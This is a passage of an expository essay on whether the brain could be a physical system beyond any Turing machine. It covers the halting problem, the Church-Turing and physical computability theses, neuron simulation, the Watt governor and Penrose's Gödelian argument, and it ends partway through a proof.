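# Could the brain be a physical system that no Turing machine can match, and could engineers still build one?

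## What it means for a brain to exceed a Turing machine

Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether a computer could do everything that a human brain does. Much of the argument concerns the Turing machine, a mathematical model of step-by-step calculation that the British mathematician Alan Turing (1936) set out in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Every digital computer can do at most what some Turing machine can do. This limit is the basis of an objection to artificial intelligence. If a brain can do things that no Turing machine can do, no digital computer can do them either, and an artificial mind equal to a human one may be impossible.

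A common reply is that the brain is a physical mechanism made by natural selection, which had no foresight and no understanding of what it was making. People have some of both, so they should be able to build another such mechanism, and in principle to understand it, whether or not it is a computer.

The objection is about computers and the reply is about mechanisms in general, so one can accept much of both. How far they conflict depends on what it would mean for a brain to exceed a Turing machine.

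### Turing machines and computable functions

A Turing machine has an unlimited paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each moment the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. For every combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, gives a table with only four states that adds two numbers:

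| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1, move right, go to state 2 | write 1, move right, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | write 0, move left, go to state 3 | write 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | write 0, move left, stay in state 3 | write 0, move left, go to state 4 |
| 4 | write 0, move right, halt | write 1, move left, stay in state 4 |

A row of 1s stands for a number and a single 0 separates the two numbers, so 2 + 3 goes onto the tape as 110111, with 0s on both sides. The head starts at the leftmost 1 and moves right until it meets the separating 0, which it changes to a 1. The tape now holds six 1s, one too many. The head continues to the end of the row, steps back, erases the last 1, returns to the left end and halts. This leaves five 1s, the correct sum, although the machine's table contains no reference to numbers or addition.

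Turing machines with longer tables can do harder jobs, but Turing showed that a single table is enough to do every job that any Turing machine can do. A machine with this table, called a universal machine, reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then behaves as that machine would. Almost every modern computer is a version of this design with finite memory.

A function pairs each input with one output, as squaring pairs 4 with 16. A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out the output for every input in finitely many steps. Addition is computable, and so is the function that gives the *n*th digit of π. Most functions are not computable, because there are far more functions than programs. Anyone can arrange all the possible programs in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can include every real number, and each real number,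 like π, has its own function that gives its digits.

### The halting problem

Counting proves that uncomputable functions exist without giving anyone a reason to care about them. The halting problem is an example that people do care about. Take a program that tries positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* with exponents *n* of 3 or more, one combination after another, and stops if it ever finds that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*. Whether it stops is the question whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and for some three and a half centuries nobody knew. Running the program would not have settled the matter, because after a billion failures the next combination might still have worked. (Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the program runs forever.)

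A solution to the halting problem would be a single program that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. The proof that no such program exists starts by assuming that one does.

1. Call the supposed program H. It takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and prints either "stops" or "runs forever", correctly in every case.
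2. The text of a program is a string of symbols like any other, so a program can take its own text as input.
3. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out what P does when P's own text is the input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on the text of D. Suppose it stops. It does so only if H printed "runs forever", and then H was wrong. Suppose it runs forever. Then H printed "stops", and H was wrong again.
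5. H therefore gives a wrong verdict in at least one case, however cleverly its author wrote it. No program solves the halting problem.

Martin Davis formulated this problem in the early 1950s, according to Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2023), although most accounts credit Turing. In 1936, Turing was addressing a related question in logic, whether a fixed procedure could decide which formulas are provable.

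It is easy to read too much into the proof. It rules out one program for all cases, and it leaves every particular case open. In fact any finite list of questions is computable, since a programmer can simply write the answers into the table. The mathematicians who settled Fermat's theorem did not thereby outdo Turing machines, and no finite record of a brain's successes could show, taken alone, that the brain exceeds them. Anyone who thinks it does needs an argument from mathematics or physics about what the brain could do given unlimited time and paper. (That is a large idealisation, but the Turing machine enjoys the same one, with its endless tape.)

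The proof also applies only to Turing machines. Copeland describes an accelerating Turing machine, which takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two moments. It writes 0 on an answer square, imitates the program in question, and changes the 0 to a 1 if that program stops. After two moments the square holds the right answer, whatever the program. Such a device may be impossible to build, but its description involves no contradiction. So if hypercomputation, the computing of functions that no Turing machine can compute, is impossible, the reason must be physical rather than logical.

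### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

Many writers have thought that the Church-Turing thesis closes this gap. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums by rote for a business or a government office, and both Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church wanted to define what such a person could calculate. Logicians call the clerk's procedure an effective method. It is a finite set of exact instructions that leads to the result in finitely many steps and that a human being could follow with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an effective method.

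Turing's main argument for the thesis was an analysis of the clerk, who can tell apart only finitely many symbols, take in only so many squares at a glance, and pass through only finitely many relevant states of mind. A finite table can hold all of that. Kurt Gödel admired the analysis but objected to the limit on states of mind, arguing that the mind in use is "constantly developing". The thesis covers only rote work, not anything else a brain does, so it could stand even if Gödel was right, because a clerk who is following rules has no need to develop.

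The thesis also doesn't cover machines in general. Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, pointed this out in 1980 when he gave a separate name to the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. In the same year, the AI pioneer Allen Newell treated the two claims as one. He noted that Turing, Church and several others had defined computability in very different ways and had all arrived at the same class of functions, and he took this agreement to mark the limit of what any mechanism can do. Copeland calls this the "equivalence fallacy", and he seems to be right. The definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can do by rote, so their agreement is good evidence about human calculation but no evidence about what some other physical device might do. Dresner (2008) accepts the separation but fairly asks why it is so hard to find a counterexample among machines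 if the thesis was only ever about human calculation.

### The physical theses

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, divided the claims about machines and about nature into modest and bold, and Copeland and Shagrir word each carefully in *Physical Computability Theses*. The modest thesis is that "Every function computed by any physical computing system is Turing computable." The bold thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, whether or not that system computes, to any specified degree of accuracy.

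The bold thesis entails the modest one, but the modest one could be true even if the bold one is false. For example, a storm might unfold in a way that no Turing machine could simulate, yet compute nothing. Piccinini widens the gap by proposing that a process is relevant to the modest thesis only if a finite observer could use it to get the values of a desired function. An uncomputable process that nobody could use this way would therefore refute the bold thesis but not the modest one. The bold thesis matters more to the dispute about brains because it applies to them whether or not they compute.

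The useful test of whether a brain exceeds a Turing machine is whether a machine can approximate what the brain does to within any chosen margin of error. Exact simulation is too strict a standard, because many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, and a Turing machine, which handles one discrete symbol at a time, cannot hold most of their exact values. The physicist David Deutsch observed in 1985 that it therefore cannot perfectly simulate any classical dynamical system. By that standard, even a pendulum exceeds a Turing machine. Addition shows the difference between exact and approximate computation. No machine can take in two uncomputable numbers whole, but given good enough approximations to them, a machine can approximate their sum as closely as anyone likes.

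Church showed in 1940 that an infinite, genuinely random sequence is uncomputable, and Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if the universe permits both genuine randomness and infinite memory. A Geiger counter with unlimited time would then be a counterexample. But a machine that computes the probabilities can reproduce everything about the counter's behaviour except the exact timing of its clicks, and few people who say that the mind surpasses computers mean that it behaves randomly. A more useful definition of a non-Turing system is a physical system whose behaviour no Turing machine could reproduce, either to any chosen accuracy or statistically.

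Copeland and Shagrir also state a "super-bold" thesis, on which every question about a physical system's behaviour has a computable answer, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable. A system can fail this standard and still be easy to simulate. For example, another machine can simulate a universal Turing machine step by step for as long as anyone likes, but no procedure determines, for every input, whether the universal machine will halt. So even if some question about a brain's long-run behaviour had no computable answer, that would not make the brain a non-Turing system.

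Once the theses are separated, a well-known argument about the brain fails. John Searle, a critic of the idea that running a program could amount to having a mind, wrote in 1992 that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, and that given Church's thesis this "follows trivially". It does not, because Church's thesis applies to procedures that a person could carry out by rote, and whether the brain's activity is such a procedure is a question about physics. *The Unexplained Intellect*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, makes this step explicit by adding a separate and plausible assumption that mathematically well-behaved language can describe how things change from one moment to the next. But the conclusion follows only if "well-behaved" means "computable", which is the point in dispute.

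Copeland and Shagrir regard all three physical theses as open empirical hypotheses. In *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) add that they know of no empirical evidence against the bold thesis, but nobody has proved it.

### Three things people mean by "the brain is not a computer"

Sometimes people who say the brain exceeds a Turing machine mean that it is not built like a digital computer. It has no tape and no single processor, and vast numbers of its cells are active at once. This is true, but it does not show that the brain can compute something a Turing machine cannot. A serial Turing machine cannot update every cell of a parallel system in one step, but it can still calculate what the parallel system will do. Differences of build do affect speed. Eliasmith imagines two machines that compute the same function, telling friend from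 foe, one in under a second and the other in nearly ten minutes. If a foe is approaching, the slower machine may not finish in time. Such a difference is serious in practice and might one day defeat a project to run a brain on a computer, but both machines are computing a computable function.

Others mean that the brain does not work by computing. They reject computationalism, which Piccinini's *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007) defines as the view that inner computations explain mental capacities. If they are right, the brain belongs with rocks and raindrops, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) lists as everyday examples of things that do not compute. But a computer can simulate something that does not itself compute, such as a falling raindrop. On Piccinini's view, the planets do not compute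 as they orbit the sun, yet astronomers' computers predict their positions. Copeland and colleagues make the same point about the whole universe, which may be computable even if it is not a computer.

The slip is easy to make from the other direction too, by supposing that the Church-Turing thesis shows the mind to be a computer. Piccinini, who spends his 2007 paper taking such arguments apart, opened his copy of a new encyclopedia and found one in the entry under his own name. He reported it in a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*

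The remaining claim is that no computer could reproduce what the brain does, however fast it ran and however much memory it had. Only this claim makes the brain a non-Turing system. Evidence that neurons are unlike transistors, or that thinking is unlike calculation, does not support it. The claim is compatible with the idea that the brain computes, provided that the brain's computation is hypercomputation.

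### Emulating, replicating and understanding

If the brain is a non-Turing system, no Turing machine could emulate it, that is, simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. That alone would not stop engineers from replicating the brain by building another physical system of the same kind, perhaps from the same materials, because the copy need not be a computer.

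Jon Doyle suggested, in a proposal Copeland discusses, that when a collection of molecules settles into equilibrium, it may be carrying out an operation beyond what Turing machines can compute. If he is right about some flask of molecules, no program could predict in general how the flask will settle, but a chemist could still fill a second flask in the same way and let it settle too. A brain would be far harder to make, but the obstacle would be one of engineering, and uncomputability alone would not add to it.

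Copying a machine is also different from understanding it. Eliasmith imagines someone finding a version of his adding machine built from water and pipes, without knowing what it is for. That person could copy it pipe by pipe and have a second working adder, but still not know that it adds. On Eliasmith's account, studying the machine might not help much either, because any physical object fits countless Turing-machine descriptions and nothing in the pipes picks out the simple one its designer had in mind. The halting problem shows that knowing the design has limits too, since a programmer may know every line of a program and have no general method for finding out whether it will stop. The reply to the objection therefore makes two claims, that people can copy a brain and that they can understand one, and an argument for the first doesn't establish the second.

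There are four main positions in this debate. Some hold that a Turing machine could simulate everything the brain does. Others, most famously the mathematician Roger Penrose, argue from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof that the brain does more than any Turing machine can. The philosopher David Chalmers replies that a brain is a mechanism whether or not it is computable, so people could in principle build another. Still others accept that the brain is entirely physical but deny that anyone could ever model it well enough to reproduce what it does.

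## The view that a computer can simulate the brain

A brain consists of cells and chemicals that obey the same physical laws as everything else. Scientists can write the laws that matter to those cells as equations, which use the present values of quantities such as voltages and concentrations to give the rate at which each one changes. A computer can solve such equations approximately, and can make the error as small as anyone likes by doing more computation. A computer with enough memory and time could therefore reproduce what a brain does, including the words the person would have spoken.

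This is the strongest case for the bold thesis as it applies to brains. It requires that the relevant laws be computable. Support for this premise comes from working models of nerve cells and from general arguments about physics. The case doesn't require that the brain be a computer, or that a simulated brain be conscious.

### A neuron in small steps

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple and widely used model of a nerve cell, shows what it means to solve an equation to any chosen accuracy. In the model, incoming current charges the cell's membrane and some of the charge leaks out again. When the voltage across the membrane reaches a threshold, the cell fires a pulse and the voltage falls back to its resting level. Between pulses the voltage *V* follows the equation

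τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*

where *V*₀ is the resting voltage, *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the resistance of the membrane, and τ is a time constant that measures how sluggishly the cell responds.

A model neuron might have a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50, a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and a steady current that makes *RI* equal to 30 millivolts. Its voltage climbs toward −40 millivolts at a rate of one tenth of the remaining gap per millisecond. A program can simulate the climb in steps of 1 millisecond. The gap starts at 30 millivolts, so the first step adds 3 and brings the voltage to −67. The gap is now 27, so the second step adds 2.7. The third adds 2.43, which brings the voltage to −61.87.

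These figures are slightly too high, because the program holds the rate of climb fixed for a whole millisecond while the model cell's rate falls continuously. Shorter steps reduce the error. This equation happens to have an exact solution, *V* = −40 − 30*e*^(−*t*/10), so the error is easy to measure:

| Length of step (ms) | Steps taken | Voltage after 10 ms (mV) | Error (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −49.830 | 1.206 |
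| 1 | 10 | −50.460 | 0.576 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −50.755 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 100 | −50.981 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | −51.031 | 0.006 |
| Exact solution | | −51.036 | |

The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step. With the coarsest step, the simulated cell fires too early, because its voltage has passed the threshold by 10 milliseconds, while the exact solution doesn't reach it until 10.99. With the finest step, the program finds the firing time to within a hundredth of a millisecond.

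Real neurons have branches, thousands of connections and many kinds of channel that let charged atoms through the membrane. Modellers represent these features with more equations, and the same method works on the larger set as long as the rates of change vary smoothly enough. Whether any set of equations captures everything that matters about a real neuron is an empirical question that can't be settled with a table about a model.

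A computer can approximate a real neuron's chance of firing, because neurons are noisy and that chance rises smoothly as the voltage approaches the threshold. A neuron with a perfectly sharp threshold would be a problem if its voltage peaked exactly at the threshold, since no approximation, however fine, would settle whether it fired. The same problem arises with a function described in Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation*, which gives 1 if two numbers are equal and 0 if they are not. No Turing machine can compute it for every pair of computable numbers, roughly because two numbers may agree in every digit the machine has checked and still differ further on.

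Chaos is a more familiar worry. In the single model neuron, small errors die away, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially, and large networks of neurons may well be chaotic. Suppose that a small difference between two brain states doubles every tenth of a second. An error of one part in a trillion would then become as large as the signal after about 40 doublings, or four seconds. A Turing machine can still compute the forecast, because it can use as many digits as needed, and ten more binary digits of precision keep the forecast good for another second. Forecasting a real brain is harder because nobody can measure its starting state to one part in a trillion.

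A simulation only has to follow a course that the brain could well have taken, and to produce each kind of behaviour about as often as the brain would. It doesn't have to predict the course the brain actually takes. If a few molecules had started out somewhere else, the brain itself would soon have taken a different course, and both courses would have been normal for it. Climate models similarly generate a realistic year of weather without predicting whether it will rain on a particular day. Rounding errors might still, in principle, push a simulation into behaviour that the real system never shows. Mathematicians have ruled this out for some well-behaved chaotic systems, but nobody has done so for the brain.

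### Gandy's conditions on machines

The neuron example covers only one model. Robin Gandy, who separated the claim about machines from Turing's claim about clerks, wanted a theorem about machines in general. His 1980 paper deals with machines that work in separate steps, with each state determining the next. He assumed that a machine's smallest parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. He then laid down four principles, which Copeland and colleagues put informally as follows.

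1. A set of possible states, together with a fixed rule that turns each state into the next, describes the machine completely.
2. For each machine, there is a limit to how complex the structure of a state can be (how deeply it can nest parts within parts).
3. The machine's states are assemblies of basic parts, and these come in a limited number of types.
4. What happens to a part at each step depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it.

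Gandy called the fourth principle the most important, and his physical assumptions are meant to justify it. A signal of limited speed can reach only a limited region in a given time, and that region can hold only a limited number of parts if each has a minimum size.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a machine of this kind. It consists of a grid of cells, each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can be any size, so there is no limit to how many cells can change at once. Turing's analysis concerns a clerk who writes one symbol at a time, so it doesn't cover such a machine. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine satisfying his four principles can.

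A brain seems to meet the condition on neighbourhoods easily, since nerve signals are far slower than light and each cell responds to its surroundings. It fits the other conditions less well, because its voltages seem to vary continuously and Gandy expressly excluded analogue machines. He also excluded some machines that obey Newton's physics, such as those with rigid rods of any length or messengers of unlimited speed. Copeland and colleagues add that his proof relies on an unstated assumption that every state follows from one immediately before it, and that certain imaginable machines would violate this assumption while respecting both of his physical ones. So the theorem covers a brain modelled in small steps, as in the table above, and the claim that those steps approximate the brain well enough needs separate support.

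Gandy's machines are also deterministic, and brains appear not to be. The channels in a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random, and a connection between two neurons often fails to pass on a signal. A Turing machine follows a fixed table, so nothing it does is random. But an engineer can connect a computer to a Geiger counter and use the clicks to decide each random event, with the right probabilities. Programs can also imitate randomness with sequences that pass statistical tests, and using these instead of true randomness probably wouldn't change how a neuron behaves.

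Random coin tosses do not let a machine compute new functions either. Suppose a machine that tosses fair coins gives the right answer at least two times in three. An ordinary machine can find that answer without coins by trying every possible sequence of tosses, increasing the length until more than half of the sequences give the same result.

### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computing machine operating by "finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised with finite resources, including analogue and random systems. He meant this to cover any object on which people can experiment, which includes brains.

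In this principle, a machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be stated finitely. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the outputs could distinguish the machine from the original when both start from corresponding inputs. If the system involves chance, each possible result must be as probable in the machine as in the original.

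An ordinary Turing machine fails this test for classical physics, in which quantities vary continuously. Deutsch replied that classical physics is false. He described a universal quantum computer, which works step by step like a Turing machine but obeys quantum theory. He argued that, as far as anyone knew in 1985, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system that loses energy to its surroundings. This computer can compute exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine. Deutsch also argued that if a physical system's behaviour depended on an uncomputable function, people could in principle use the system to compute that function. So if he is right about the quantum computer, no brain depends on such a function.

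Deutsch did not claim to have proved the principle. He compared it to the third law of thermodynamics, under which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. No single measurement could refute that law, because no thermometer can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature very slightly above it. Similarly, no experiment could show that all of the infinitely many possible programs fail to simulate a given system. But a theory of physics could contradict the principle, and if that theory passed enough other tests, Deutsch would count the principle as refuted.

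Deutsch suggested that such a theory might predict that a certain device can tell, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. Experimenters could test the device against an ordinary computer that runs programs and lists those that halt. If the computer ever listed a program that the device had classified as never halting, the theory would be false. Deutsch saw nothing paradoxical in a device that passed. In his view, even a machine's ability to add is a fact about physics, not logic.

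The principle is therefore only as secure as the physics behind it. Anyone who expects a successor to quantum theory with uncomputable laws will not accept it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject it for other reasons. They hold that nobody can model the brain well enough to reproduce what it does.

Quantum systems can also take enormous amounts of memory and time to simulate. To describe 50 particles that can each be in two states, an ordinary computer may have to store 2⁵⁰ numbers, about a thousand trillion. For 300 particles, it may need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no one will ever build that computer. But a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so it can finish the calculation in finitely many steps, which makes the behaviour computable. Deutsch's quantum computer would do some of these tasks much faster, but it would not compute any function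 that a Turing machine can't. If brains relied on large quantum states, simulating them on ordinary computers could be hopeless in practice, but a Turing machine could still do it in principle. If they don't, equations like the neuron's may be enough, and the computing power needed depends mainly on how much detail the simulation needs.

### The brain as a controller

Some people who regard the brain as a wholly physical mechanism think it is a mistake to compare it with a computer. They see it as a control system, which senses the state of something and acts to keep it where it should be. Their best-known example is the governor that James Watt used to regulate the speed of his steam engines. *The Watt Governor* (Leine, 2004) dates this to 1787.

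The engine turns a vertical spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward. The rising arms close a valve in the steam pipe, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

The Australian philosopher Tim van Gelder asked in 1995 how a programmer would have done the same job. A computer would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the change in steam pressure that would correct any difference, calculate how far to turn the valve for that change, turn it, and start again. Watt's device goes through none of these stages. Van Gelder described the movement of its arms with one equation:

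d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* is the strength of gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right is the outward swing, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is the drag that stops the arms from swinging forever. At a steady speed the forces balance and the arms settle at a fixed angle. If the arms are 25 centimetres long, the angle is about 52 degrees when the spindle turns 76 times a minute and about 61 degrees when it turns 86 times a minute.

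In the passages that Murphy (2015) quotes, van Gelder takes computation to be the manipulation of symbolic representations according to rules. He argues that the governor contains no representations and so "cannot be computational". To the obvious objection that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, he replies that the two match only when the engine is running steadily. At other times each is continuously changing the other, a relation he considers too close and too complicated to call representation.

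Murphy objects that representation can take many forms and need not resemble a model or an image. The objection seems fair. A thermometer also lags when the weather changes, and people still say it shows the temperature. But even if the arm angle is a representation, the governor does not measure, compare and calculate in turn, so van Gelder's contrast with the programmer's version still holds.

Van Gelder's larger claim was that the mind may work more like the governor than like the program. One of his examples comes from the psychologist Scott Kelso. People who wag both index fingers slowly can move them either in step or in opposition. Above a certain speed, they can no longer keep up the opposed movement, and their fingers fall into step. When they slow down, they can move their fingers in opposition again only at a somewhat lower speed. Kelso and his coworkers predicted this pattern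 from a single equation for the timing of one finger relative to the other, without supposing that the brain sends each finger a list of instructions. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models*, which presents a formal causal model of the governor, credits van Gelder's use of the governor with inspiring a revolution in cognitive science.

None of this makes the governor hard to simulate. A program can store the angle of the arms, their speed of movement and the speed of the engine, and update all of them in small steps as it did the neuron's voltage. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), gave an even simpler equation for regulators that act directly on a machine:

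*M* d*v*/d*t* = *P* − *R* − *F*(*v* − *V*)

In this equation *v* is the machine's speed, *V* its normal speed, *M* its inertia, *P* the driving power, *R* the resistance, and *F* the strength of the regulator. The equation has the same form as the neuron's, so the neuron program can simulate the machine with only its numbers changed. *M*/*F* replaces the 10-millisecond time constant, and the speed climbs or falls toward *V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*, just as the voltage climbed toward −40 millivolts.

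Van Gelder accepts this. He wrote in 1998 that most, if not all, of the systems of this kind that matter to cognitive science appear to be computable, but that being computable does not make them digital computers. His disagreement with the computer view is about how to explain thinking, and he could be entirely right about the brain even if a Turing machine can match it.

In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* from his 2026 book, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the brain cannot literally be a computer because nobody can program it. Programming something means changing its parts freely to achieve a goal. Evolution doesn't do this, because it has no goals and because genes specify proteins, not the strengths of individual connections between neurons. Learning does change the connections, but only in ways the cells' biology allows, and a cat cannot set its own connections so that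 it plays chess. Early neural modelling showed that a network of simple artificial neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses its connections suitably. Brette points out that the same is true of a pile of transistors if someone wires them suitably, and nobody calls the pile a computer.

Brette's conclusion is less convincing when he extends it from brains to people. He counts a system as programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way, and Turing's clerk, a person, fits that description fairly well while at work. In any case, a computer can simulate things that nobody can program. Brette also stresses that the strengths of the connections in a living brain change along with everything else, while modellers often hold them fixed. A simulation can include those changes by adding an equation for each connection.

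Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, doubts that Turing machines help us much in understanding minds or AI. *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (2002) traces computers to two older kinds of machine, those that automated physical processes, as Watt's governor would have done, and those that operated on abstract things such as numbers. Sloman argues that people could have developed computers and AI without Turing's mathematics, and that computers invite comparison with animal brains because of their practical abilities. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996), he had already argued that computation in Turing's sense is too general to explain the mind, since many computations involve nothing mental and some are merely abstract structures in which nothing happens. He may well be right, but even if Turing's notion of computation can't explain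 how a brain works, it could still define the limit of what a computer could reproduce.

### Building governors before there was a theory of them

Engineers built governors in large numbers before anyone could explain all of their behaviour. Maxwell's paper appeared 81 years after the date Leine gives for Watt's device. By then England had more than 75,000 governors, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides that calls the paper the first theoretical study of the subject.

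Maxwell was trying to explain why some governors failed to keep a machine's speed steady. After a disturbance, the speed may settle down or move further and further from normal, with or without swinging back and forth. He noted that inventors attended to how their governors were supposed to act and generally overlooked the swings. Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer, had built a governor whose strength he could adjust. As he increased it, the machine corrected its speed more quickly, until the governor began a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

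Maxwell showed that a machine is stable only if certain solutions of an equation are negative or, if complex, have negative real parts. For a governor like Jenkin's, he turned this into an exact condition, which builders could meet by hanging a weight in a thick liquid to damp the swings. For a combination of two governors, which he said "has been constructed and used," he found two conditions necessary for stability but could not show that they were sufficient. According to the slides, Edward John Routh found the general solution in 1876.

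These engineers had some understanding of their machines. Watt knew what he wanted his governor to do, and anyone who watches one can see roughly why it works. They had no theory to predict when a governor would fail, so they managed by adjusting the machines they had.

### The Church-Turing fallacy

Many writers besides Searle have reasoned that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure, that the brain is a mechanism, and that a computer could therefore simulate the brain. Copeland and Piccinini call this the Church-Turing fallacy.

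Copeland traces the view that a computer can simulate the brain to a myth that Turing's 1936 paper established the limits of what any machine can compute. According to Copeland, neither Turing nor Church endorsed or even stated this claim, but it has spread through cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. He partly blames the vocabulary. Logicians call a procedure "mechanical" if a clerk could follow it by rote, so asking whether a machine could follow a procedure that no clerk could sounds like a contradiction, and few people ask. Asking shows that the argument for the view fails, because "mechanical" describes rote procedures in its first step and physical mechanisms in its second. Copeland thinks that nothing now known rules out a brain that computes more than a Turing machine can, but this is not evidence that any brain does.

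Copeland's complaint applies to Deutsch's history, which credits Church and Turing with the conjecture that the limits they found apply universally. But Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on that history, because he restates the conjecture as a claim about physics and defends it with quantum theory. The neuron example doesn't depend on Turing's thesis either, because it starts from an equation for the voltage across a membrane. The simulation will fail if real neurons use an uncomputable process that such equations leave out. Physicists and biologists would have to find out whether they do.

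## The view that the brain does more than any Turing machine

Roger Penrose thinks logic alone shows that the usual equations for neurons leave something out. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can establish truths that no Turing machine could, so their brains must use a process that no Turing machine can simulate. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had drawn an even stronger conclusion from the same theorem in 1961. In 2006 the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues offered another argument, which starts from a contest between Turing machines.

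The accelerating Turing machine shows that there is no contradiction in the idea of a machine that can do more than any Turing machine. Turing himself had already described another such machine.

### Turing machines with an oracle

In his 1938 PhD thesis, Turing added an extra part to a Turing machine and called it an oracle. As Copeland explains in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, the machine writes a question on its tape, puts a special symbol at each end, and enters a "call" state. The oracle then puts the machine into one state for yes or another for no, and the machine goes back to following its ordinary table of instructions. The questions are all instances of a problem that no Turing machine can solve. With an oracle for the halting problem, a machine could have settled Fermat's Last Theorem by submitting a single question, whether the program that searches for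 exceptions ever stops.

The machine is otherwise ordinary. It has a finite table and works on separate symbols in definite steps. Copeland therefore thinks the brain might be an oracle machine, or that an oracle machine might simulate it even if no Turing machine can. He calls the view that the mind is equivalent to a Turing machine "narrow mechanism", and the view that it is a machine of some kind, perhaps a more powerful one, "wide mechanism". A person can reject narrow mechanism and still believe that the brain is a machine.

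Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, objects to treating an oracle as a machine part. Turing wrote that he would not go further into its nature "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine", and Copeland cites only the start of that sentence. Hodges thinks Turing wanted to explore what purely mechanical processes can't do, and he is probably right about Turing's intent. But if Turing meant by "machine" what he had meant in 1936, his remark is true by definition, and it leaves open whether some other physical device could do the oracle's job. He hadn't been thinking about construction in 1936 either, and when someone asked him whether a universal Turing machine could be built, he said it would have to be as big as the Albert Hall.

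The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different reason for excluding such parts from the mind. He argued in 1978 that psychologists must explain intelligence by breaking the mind into parts so simple that they need no intelligence themselves. He thought such parts could only do computable things, because a part that did anything uncomputable would be a little expert in the head whose own intelligence was unexplained. Copeland replies that a part could have no intelligence and still do something uncomputable, just as components in the analogue computers of the 1930s performed integration without understanding calculus. This is a good reply, although engineers had built the integrators and nobody has built an oracle.

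So wide mechanism is a coherent view. To show that it is true and narrow mechanism false, someone would have to point to something brains do that Turing machines can't. Lucas and Penrose both point to how mathematicians respond to Gödel's theorem.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are explicit enough for a program to check whether a proof obeys them. A program can also list every theorem by working through all possible proofs. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

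In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for elementary arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. For a system F, he constructed a statement G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G(F), then G(F) would be false, and F could also prove that it is false, because elementary arithmetic is enough to verify a proof. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

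Much of this reasoning can be carried out within F itself. Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that a system of this kind can prove that if it is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true. But by Gödel's second theorem, it can't prove its own consistency.

Penrose prefers a version about programs, which is close to the proof that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose mathematicians have a procedure A for showing that programs never stop. A takes the number of a program and an input. It is sound, meaning that it halts only if the program runs forever on that input. A itself may also run forever, in which case it shows nothing about the program.

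1. Number all the programs, and write C(q, n) for program q running on input n. A halts on q and n only if C(q, n) never stops.
2. Give A the same number n twice. What A does now depends only on n, so some program on the list does the same thing. Call it program k.
3. Run program k on its own number. C(k, k) does exactly what A does when it gets k and k.
4. If A halted here, C(k, k) would halt too. But A halts only if C(k, k) never stops, so A can't halt.
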